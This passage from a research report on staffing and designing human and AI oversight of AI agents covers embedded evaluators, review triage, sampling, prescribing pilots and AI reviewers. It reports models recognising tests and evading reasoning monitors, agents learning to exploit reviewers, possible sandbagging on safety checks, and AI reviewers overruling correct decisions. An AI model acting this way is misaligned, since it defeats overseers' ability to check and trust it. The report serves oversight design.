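| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | Selected models, saved training versions, training data and monitoring systems | OpenAI may ask to redact confidential evidence, and has to confirm what staff say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
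| METR at OpenAI | Two planned assessments | Versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected internal tests | OpenAI may ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
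| Goodfire at OpenAI | Interpretability researchers | Model internals | Mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it will give its unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly treats the right to explain the limits of its work as essential. These rights let readers tell whether an assessor found no problems or could not examine the question.

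OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet Altman's promise. Mowshowitz also thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. In December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported that the restrictions might prevent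 Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

Anthropic gives assessors broader access, but outsiders may still be unable to check the resulting report. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, emphasises that the company can't veto METR's conclusions. METR stated its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it couldn't discuss, so readers know where they have to trust its judgment. Redactions hardly affected the conclusions of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an earlier pilot with four companies. As assessors see more sensitive material, they may be able to publish a smaller share of it.

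Outside reviewers do find problems. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report that deals with AI doing research. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report. It found the report's own evidence inadequate, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one.

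Fast review is harder to achieve. Anthropic's next risk report, in August, covered its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) appeared on 5 November and concluded that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months, as METR estimates, they would have about doubled between 15 July and 5 November. By then, Anthropic had probably already improved on the models reviewed.

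None of these terms ties the number of assessors to the amount of work. Apollo has six people for four months, however many models OpenAI trains in that time. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such programmes may achieve little if evaluators get too few resources. A better agreement would specify a measure of workload, such as the number of major training runs or newly granted agent permissions, and require more assessors when it rises.

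The assessors' funding makes that difficult. According to *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, although companies give it access and free use of their models. It relies on donations and can't accept any made by or at the direction of employees of leading AI companies. Transluce isn't taking payment for its pilot either. Refusing payment avoids the problem that Washington Mutual's supervisor had, but an assessor's income then depends on donors and doesn't rise with its workload. In its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR sought about $5 million for each of its main lines of work in 2026.

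Much more money is available from companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, a combined average of at least $400 million a year. But Accenture also helps businesses deploy AI, so it has more to lose from a critical report than METR does. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. One solution would be a compulsory levy on every developer, paid into a fund that an independent body distributes, so that no company could choose its assessor or cut the assessor's budget after a bad review.

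### When the supervised company does the checking

A supervisor that can't afford enough reviewers can authorise the supervised company's own staff to check its work. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long certified aircraft this way. Its acting head told the Senate in 2019 that doing all the work itself would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Company engineers also know the aircraft better than anyone at the agency, and commercial flying had become extremely safe under this system.

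The Boeing 737 MAX showed how delegation can fail. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a program called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. Boeing originally let MCAS move the horizontal tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. During development, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and let the program act at low speeds too.

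This change literally expanded MCAS's authority, and the right reviewers didn't examine it. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers, including those responsible for the safety assessment, did not. An international panel of aviation regulators concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess whether Boeing's proposed checks were adequate. The FAA at first delegated about a third of the certification plans to Boeing, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91.

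The inspector general had reported in October 2015 that the FAA lacked "an effective staffing model" for overseeing delegated work. The company's reviewers also had divided loyalties. In a 2016 internal Boeing survey, cited in a House committee's final report in 2020, 39% of the responding staff who did this work for the FAA perceived undue pressure. More FAA engineers wouldn't necessarily have prevented the crashes, since Boeing's safety assessment also assumed that pilots would react faster than they did. But a supervisor with too few people is less likely to notice that a company has changed a system after the original review.

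Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules. A law passed in December 2020 required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it, and restricted it from delegating the review of critical new features until it had checked the assumptions about human behaviour behind them. The purchasing office could likewise let its own staff check routine orders, while reviewers who don't report to the office's manager decide on new powers. Those reviewers should also decide on any increase in a power they have already approved, however small it seems to the people who want it.

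### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts duties on both the companies that make high-risk systems and the organisations that use them. Article 14 requires makers to design systems that people can oversee effectively, with oversight measures that fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Overseers must be able to disregard an output or stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. Both articles take effect on the same dates, starting in December 2027.

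Neither article sets a caseload, a minimum time per decision or a ratio of reviewers to systems. The closest rule to a staffing level covers remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

A company could therefore assign one well-trained person to thousands of decisions a day without breaking any numerical rule. A regulator could still argue that such oversight isn't effective, or that "necessary support" includes enough time, but it would need the company's review times, backlog and catch rates to make that argument. A fixed ratio would be easier to enforce, but it would suit the work badly because a reviewer can check many more small orders than new credentials in an hour.

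### Whether public bodies have the capacity

Public authorities also need people to enforce these duties. Article 70 of the AI Act requires member states to give their authorities adequate money and staff, including enough permanently available experts, and to report on those resources every two years. Here too, the law does not specify how many people are needed.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the rules of 20 jurisdictions, including the EU, that host none of the most advanced developers. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies had mandates older than general-purpose AI, so many have taken on this work on top of existing duties. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on their findings. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction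 in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated.

The survey maps legal provisions, so it is better evidence about mandates than about staffing. It still suggests that adding evaluators alone would achieve little in many of these places, because findings don't reduce risk if nobody has to act on them. Rost rates the FDA's regime for AI medical devices as strong on accountability, partly because the agency can order recalls and withdraw authorisation. By early 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 such devices, most of them narrow systems that its reviewers could still assess.

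The work is probably growing. Schwab and colleagues cite the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. Some of that increase may reflect closer attention, and few incidents need a full investigation. But an authority whose budget depends on an annual political decision has no equivalent of the FDA's adjustment to fund more posts when its workload rises. It could at least publish the hours it spends on each investigation and the number of incidents it had to leave unexamined, which would give lawmakers a basis for setting the budget.

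## Getting more from each hour of review

When reviewers can't examine everything, some items go unread, even if nobody chose which ones. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites measurements of 22,000 software developers by the company Faros AI. As their teams came to rely heavily on AI, the number of code changes merged without any review rose 31.3%, although nobody had decided to stop reviewing them. Faros sells software to such teams, so it has an interest in the result. The purchasing office's operator can instead decide which items get a full review, which get a random check and which an AI system checks first.

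### Sorting by harm, reversibility and novelty

Reid and colleagues suggest leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and keeping people for actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or uncertain. Nearly everything a purchasing office does is external, so its operator would sort mainly by harm, reversibility and novelty:

| Item | Review |
|---|---|
| New payment login, higher spending limit | Full review before it takes effect |
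| Large payment that nobody can recover, first contract of its kind | Full review before it takes effect |
| Large repeat order that the office can cancel | Full review afterwards, within the cancellation period |
| Small repeat order from a familiar supplier | Random sample afterwards |
| Reading a price list | Software checks, with an occasional random check |

A formula from Bartolucci and Vivo shows why potential harm matters so much. In their model, a reviewer who weighs the cost of errors against the cost of delay should examine an item only if its chance of containing an error is above

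$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}$$

K is the loss if an error gets through, κ measures how quickly review reduces the risk, and θ is the cost of an hour of review, including the delay to everything else in the queue. Suppose κ is 2, so an hour of review removes about 86% of the risk, and θ is $100. If an error would cost $10,000, items with an error chance above 0.5% are worth reviewing. If it would cost $1 million, the threshold falls to 0.005%, so practically every such item is worth reviewing.

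The threshold also rises when the queue is long. If delays push θ up to $1,000, the reviewer of $10,000 items should skip anything with an error chance below 5%. Skipping each item may be reasonable, but busy periods such as the end of a financial year often bring riskier items too, so scrutiny falls when the office most needs it. The formula also can't be applied to a new kind of action, because there are no past cases for estimating the chance of an error.

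The operator should therefore decide in advance what stays under full review however long the queue gets:

- every new power, and every increase in an existing one
- serious actions that nobody can undo
- the first uses of a new power
- any change that reduces what reviewers can see or stop, including a change to the sorting rules

Anthropic has built a similar list into the classifier that checks its coding agent's commands. The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending a user's code or passwords to an outside party. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

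Agents shouldn't sort their own requests, and a fixed threshold is risky even if somebody else does the sorting. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that an adversary who learns which cases get little review can aim just below the threshold. They suggest making inspection partly random, so that every category has some chance of being checked.

### What a random sample can show

If a share p of items is faulty and reviewers catch a share d of the faults they look at, the chance that n random checks find at least one fault is

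$$1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

With 1% of items faulty, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one faulty item. If reviewers catch only half of the faulty items they check, the chance of finding one drops to 78%, and they would need almost 600 checks to restore it to 95%. The operator can therefore conclude little from a clean sample unless they have measured the catch rate. Even with perfect reviewers, 300 clean checks are consistent with a fault rate of up to about 1%.

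Checking a random sample of orders is a good way to estimate how often things go wrong, but a poor way to stop any particular disaster. The accuracy of the estimate depends mostly on the number of checks, so 300 checks are about as informative for 100,000 orders as for 10,000. The chance that the sample includes a specific order is the share of orders that reviewers check. If one of 10,000 orders would send the year's budget to a fraudster, a sample of 300 has a 3% chance of including it. Even if it does, the money may be gone by the time a reviewer looks.

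Checking only a sample of the small orders that the office can cancel saves a lot of time. In week 17 the office has 94 items to review and capacity for 72. Suppose half of its 74 high-risk actions are cancellable repeat orders, and reviewers start checking a random fifth of those orders. The load would fall to about 64 items and stay within capacity until week 24. The spare time would clear only about 28 of the 110 items already waiting. Exempting a similar number of orders from review would save slightly more time, but the operator would no longer know how many of them were faulty.

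### Tightening and loosening inspection

Manufacturers have long adjusted how much they inspect according to results. Under ISO 2859-1, an international standard for goods that arrive in batches, an inspector checks a random sample and accepts the whole batch if the sample contains no more than a set number of faults. For a batch of 501 to 1,200 items and a quality limit of 1%, the usual plan under normal inspection is to check 80 items and allow up to two faults. Under tightened inspection, the sample is still 80 items but only one fault is allowed. A batch with 5% faulty items would pass normal inspection about 23% of the time and tightened inspection about 9%.

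The 1999 edition of the standard has these rules for switching between levels:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | Inspectors reject two batches within five or fewer in a row |
| Tightened to normal | Inspectors accept five batches in a row |
| Tightened to stopped | Inspectors reject five batches in total during tightened inspection |
| Stopped to tightened | The supplier has improved its process |
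| Normal to reduced | 10 to 15 good batches in a row (depending on the plan), steady production and the agreement of whoever is responsible |
| Reduced to normal | Inspectors reject one batch, or production becomes irregular |

A supplier needs at least ten good batches to earn lighter inspection and can lose it with one bad batch. Tightening inspection is also compulsory, while reducing it is optional. Both features would suit the purchasing office, where managers face constant pressure to loosen review and rarely any to tighten it.

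But the standard is meant for a continuing series of batches from a steady process. If each week's small orders counted as one batch, the office would need at least ten weeks to qualify for reduced inspection. It would gain 50 units of authority in that time, so its process would hardly be steady. The sampling plans also allow some faults by design, which makes them unsuitable for payment credentials.

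### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah is using a staged schedule for doctors' review of AI prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health launched a one-year pilot in which an AI system issues initial prescriptions for creams and other topical treatments for mild to moderate acne. According to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*, doctors stay involved in each of the first 100 prescriptions. The AI system then prescribes on its own, with doctors reviewing the prescriptions afterwards until the total reaches 500 and only a sample after that.

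Finding no faults in 100 prescriptions would still be consistent with a fault rate of about 3%, and finding none in 500 with a rate of about 0.6%. Either result may be acceptable for acne creams if severe cases go to a human doctor, but it would be weak evidence of safety for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand.

A review schedule can depend on results as well as on the number of cases reviewed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a pilot in which the company Legion uses an AI system to renew existing psychiatric prescriptions. Physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go out, and the system passes this stage if they agree with more than 98% of its decisions. They review the next 1,000 after the prescriptions go out, and the system passes if they agree with more than 99%. Reviews then cover only a random monthly sample. If physicians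 noticed every error, a system that was wrong 3% of the time would have about a 13% chance of passing the first stage and almost no chance of passing the second.

That assumption is the weak point, because a physician who approves everything without reading it also produces 100% agreement. Planting known errors in the cases would show whether high agreement reflects a good system or inattentive physicians.

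Some doctors think Utah has moved too fast. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports that in April 2026 the state's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending an earlier pilot by the company Doctronic. The pilot had been renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions since January. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter recommending the suspension.

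Utah's *Regulatory Relief Process* page states that companies should regularly publish a pilot's current phase and the dates it moved between phases. The purchasing office could keep a similar record for its managers and auditors.

### What should restart full review

A record of good decisions supports lighter review only of similar decisions. Doctronic's pilot applies this principle to each class of drug separately. According to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, physicians review the first 250 renewals in a class, and review of that class then drops to a random sample of about 10%. A good record with blood-pressure pills therefore doesn't reduce the review of asthma drugs.

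Utah's agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also limits the pilot to the services in the company's proposal. Every party has to sign any amendment, so Nolla's permission can't grow unnoticed. An amendment would be a natural time to ask whether the count should start again.

The purchasing office gains powers every week, so if each one restarted the whole schedule, nothing would ever leave full review. A more practical rule would restart only what the change could have affected:

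| Event | What returns to closer review |
|---|---|
| A new power or a higher limit | Actions that use it, and older actions that it makes more harmful |
| A new model behind the agents, or major new instructions | Everything those agents handle |
| A serious fault | The category where it happened and any category with the same weakness |
| A sudden jump in volume or a new kind of supplier | The affected category |
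| A fall in the reviewers' catch rate | Every category where lighter review relied on their results |

Actions an agent has long performed are easy to overlook. Suppose an agent has drafted thousands of purchase suggestions with few mistakes, and a buyer has always checked them before ordering. If the office then connects the drafts directly to its payment system, a mistake that used to take the buyer a minute to fix could now cost the company money. The agent has no new tool, but it built its track record while the buyer was catching its errors.

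Some restarts can be automatic. Anthropic's coding agent goes back to asking its user for approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The purchasing office could have a similar trigger if its reviewers have time for the extra work. If they don't, the affected agents should pause.

### When an AI reviewer saves time

An AI system can read a contract in seconds, but a person may still have to check its findings and deal with whatever it missed. Bartolucci and Vivo give a condition for AI assistance to reduce the total demand on people:

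$$r + p(r)\,\mu_R < \tau_H$$

Here r is the time a person spends checking the AI system's output, p(r) is the chance that an error still gets through, μ_R is the average time to repair the damage, and τ_H is the time the task takes by hand. The model covers tasks that AI drafts and people check. It applies to AI reviewers by analogy if the draft is a recommendation to approve or refuse.

In the purchasing office, a full review takes an hour. Suppose a person can check an AI reviewer's findings in 15 minutes, and each fault that gets through takes 20 hours to sort out. If faults get through in 2% of items, the average total is 0.25 + 0.02 × 20, or 0.65 hours per item, which is less than the hour a full review takes. At 4%, the average is 1.05 hours, so using the AI reviewer takes longer than a full review.

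That comparison is slightly biased against the AI reviewer, because people miss faults too. If one item in ten is faulty and human reviewers catch 90% of the faults, faults get through in 1% of items and add 0.2 hours of repairs to each review. The AI reviewer, at 1.05 hours, then takes less time than a person, at 1.2 hours. But it also lets through four times as many faults, so an operator who compared only working time could choose the faster arrangement and get much weaker review. The operator should require an acceptable catch rate before comparing times.

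Repairs are also easy to leave out of the total. If the finance department fixes a duplicate payment, the review team's timesheets won't include that work. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI can look cheap when customers, auditors or other teams have to do the work it creates. They recommend tracking items after approval and recording whether they come back.

At 0.65 hours per item, AI reviewers would help the purchasing office considerably, but not permanently. If AI assisted with every high-risk action and people kept reviewing all 20 weekly items from new authority by hand, the load would reach capacity in week 20 instead of week 6. After that, the office would again have to hire or limit its authority.

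### Shared blind spots

Reid and colleagues warn that AI judges can make correlated errors with the system they are judging, or be too inclined to agree with it. If two checkers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 4%. If they miss the same faults, together they still miss 20%.

Anthropic's seeded-error study suggests that even people and software can have trouble spotting the same errors. The human testers blocked 15% of the dangerous commands that the classifier also blocked, but only 5% of the ones it missed. An operator who adds human review after an AI check therefore can't assume that people will catch the remaining errors at their usual rate.

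Basing the AI reviewer on a different developer's model may reduce the overlap, but models trained on similar material can still share mistakes. Giving the reviewer different evidence is probably more reliable. A reviewer that reads only the purchasing agent's summary will repeat any error in it, while one that compares the order with the bank's records could find the error. The operator can measure the remaining overlap by giving both checkers the same seeded errors and counting how many both miss.

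Training can create blind spots as well. If the office trains its agents to get past the AI reviewer, they may learn to exploit the reviewer's weaknesses instead of making better purchases. For this reason, Reid and colleagues advise keeping safety monitors' scores out of any training signal.

### Who checks the checker

An AI reviewer needs testing, preferably by people who didn't build it. Anthropic hired Apollo Research for a two-week pilot test of its classifier, in which Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened the classifier against the attacks that succeeded, and Apollo then tested it on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of the attacks the old one had caught. Operators should therefore repeat old tests after every update.

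Testing an AI reviewer is a good use of skilled people's scarce time because the hours required depend mainly on how many reviewers and versions there are, not on how many items they process. However, the results are reliable only if the reviewer behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was much more likely than an earlier model to mention in its written reasoning that it might be in a test, and Transformer reports that Apollo Research found its tests less useful as a result. Operators can make tests harder to recognise by reusing real past cases instead of inventing artificial ones. OpenAI also found that models of this class could evade the monitors that read their reasoning, though largely in tests that instructed them to. On OpenAI's overall measures, Astra was less likely than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions.

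An AI reviewer might also do worse work on safety checks than on other tasks without disclosing it. To test for this, the office could give the reviewer the same contracts twice, describing the task once as a safety check and once as ordinary business analysis, and compare how many faults it finds each time.

### When a reviewer may overrule

An AI reviewer can also do harm by replacing good decisions with bad ones. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, tested whether limiting its power to overrule would help. In the experiment, one AI agent chose among seven options. It had to satisfy a fixed requirement first and then pick the best option that remained. A second agent reviewed the choice under one of two rules:

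- **Broad override:** the reviewer's recommendation became final as long as the software could read it.
- **Evidence gate:** the recommendation became final only if the reviewer correctly showed that the original choice broke the requirement and that the replacement met it. A program checked the figures against the task data.

Ali applied both rules to the same reviewer responses, so any difference came from the reviewer's power, not its reasoning. The test used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, on 96 tasks about choosing a policy and 96 about choosing public projects. Each task appeared with a correct proposal, one that broke the requirement, and one that met it but wasn't the best.

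| Task and model | Correct proposals spoiled by broad override | Best possible repairs of violations lost under the gate | Other improvements lost under the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, Qwen | 88.5% | 0% | 2.1% |
| Policy, Mistral | 88.5% | 0% | 6.3% |
| Projects, Qwen | 59.4% | 2.1% | 51.0% |
| Projects, Mistral | 40.6% | 0% | 87.5% |

The gate spoiled no correct proposals and kept nearly all the repairs. On the project tasks, it also blocked many real improvements, because a reviewer can't prove a violation when a proposal is allowed but mediocre. Which rule gives better choices therefore depends on how often the first agent is right. On the project tasks, the gate did better if more than 46% of the proposals that met the requirement were already the best choice with Qwen, or more than 68% with Mistral. On the policy tasks, the thresholds were only 2% and 7%. If nine in ten of the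 purchasing office's items are sound, the gate would be the better rule even at the highest threshold.

Telling reviewers that they could leave a proposal alone was not a reliable substitute. In a further test with 48 tasks, Ali let the two reviewing models, Qwen and Mistral, keep a proposal, replace it or pass it to someone else. Qwen kept all 48 correct proposals but also kept 19 of the 48 that broke the requirement. Mistral replaced all 48 correct proposals with worse ones. Neither model passed any proposal to someone else.

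The rules guarantee the direction of some of these results, as Ali acknowledges, because a gate that allows only proven repairs can't spoil a correct proposal. The sizes of the effects come from two small models working on neat tables with known answers, with the same model both proposing and reviewing. Stronger reviewers would probably spoil fewer good decisions. A gate also checks only the requirements it is given, so an office that forgot to require competing quotations would get no protection against a rigged purchase.

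Evidence gates should still suit purchasing fairly well, because many of its rules concern spending limits, approved suppliers and matching documents. An AI reviewer could block an order by itself if it cites a limit that the order exceeds and a program confirms the figures. If its only objection is that another supplier would be better, it could send the case to a person. Ali suggests a similar combination but didn't test it. The office would have to limit these referrals too, or an overcautious AI reviewer would fill the human review queue.

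### One owner for a whole batch

Even with good sorting, people may face hundreds of small decisions that are too similar to hold their attention. Romanchuk and Bondar propose making one person responsible for the overall result of each batch. That person would approve the batch's purpose, limits and total cost beforehand, then check a random sample of the decisions.

Reid and colleagues raise the idea of approving agents' plans instead of trying to assess everything an agent might do, but leave it as an open question. The closest evidence in favour is that users of Anthropic's coding agent reject its plans far more often than its individual commands, although they may not be catching more of the dangerous actions.

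The time savings could be large. If the purchasing office places 500 small repeat orders in a month, checking each for five minutes would take about 42 hours. An owner who spends two hours on the plan and limits, then checks 60 random orders, would need seven hours. But even if all 60 are fine, the batch could still plausibly contain about 23 faulty orders. That is tolerable if each order is small and cancellable, but not if one of them could empty an account.

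Batching works only if the items are alike. Requests for new powers should be reviewed separately, because a reviewer could easily miss one dangerous credential in a list of routine requests. The owner who approves a batch should also have the authority to spend its total. If 500 orders may cost up to $1,000 each, someone who can approve only $1,000 shouldn't be able to approve the whole batch, which could cost $500,000.

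Owners also need the power to act. Reid and colleagues recommend that reviewers be able to stop an agent, withdraw its access to tools and reverse its actions. Without those powers, an owner can only take the blame afterwards. Owners also need a manageable number of batches. If each batch takes seven hours, a reviewer with 24 hours a week can properly own three new ones a week. If a manager assigns 20, the reviewer will sign off on them without properly reviewing them.
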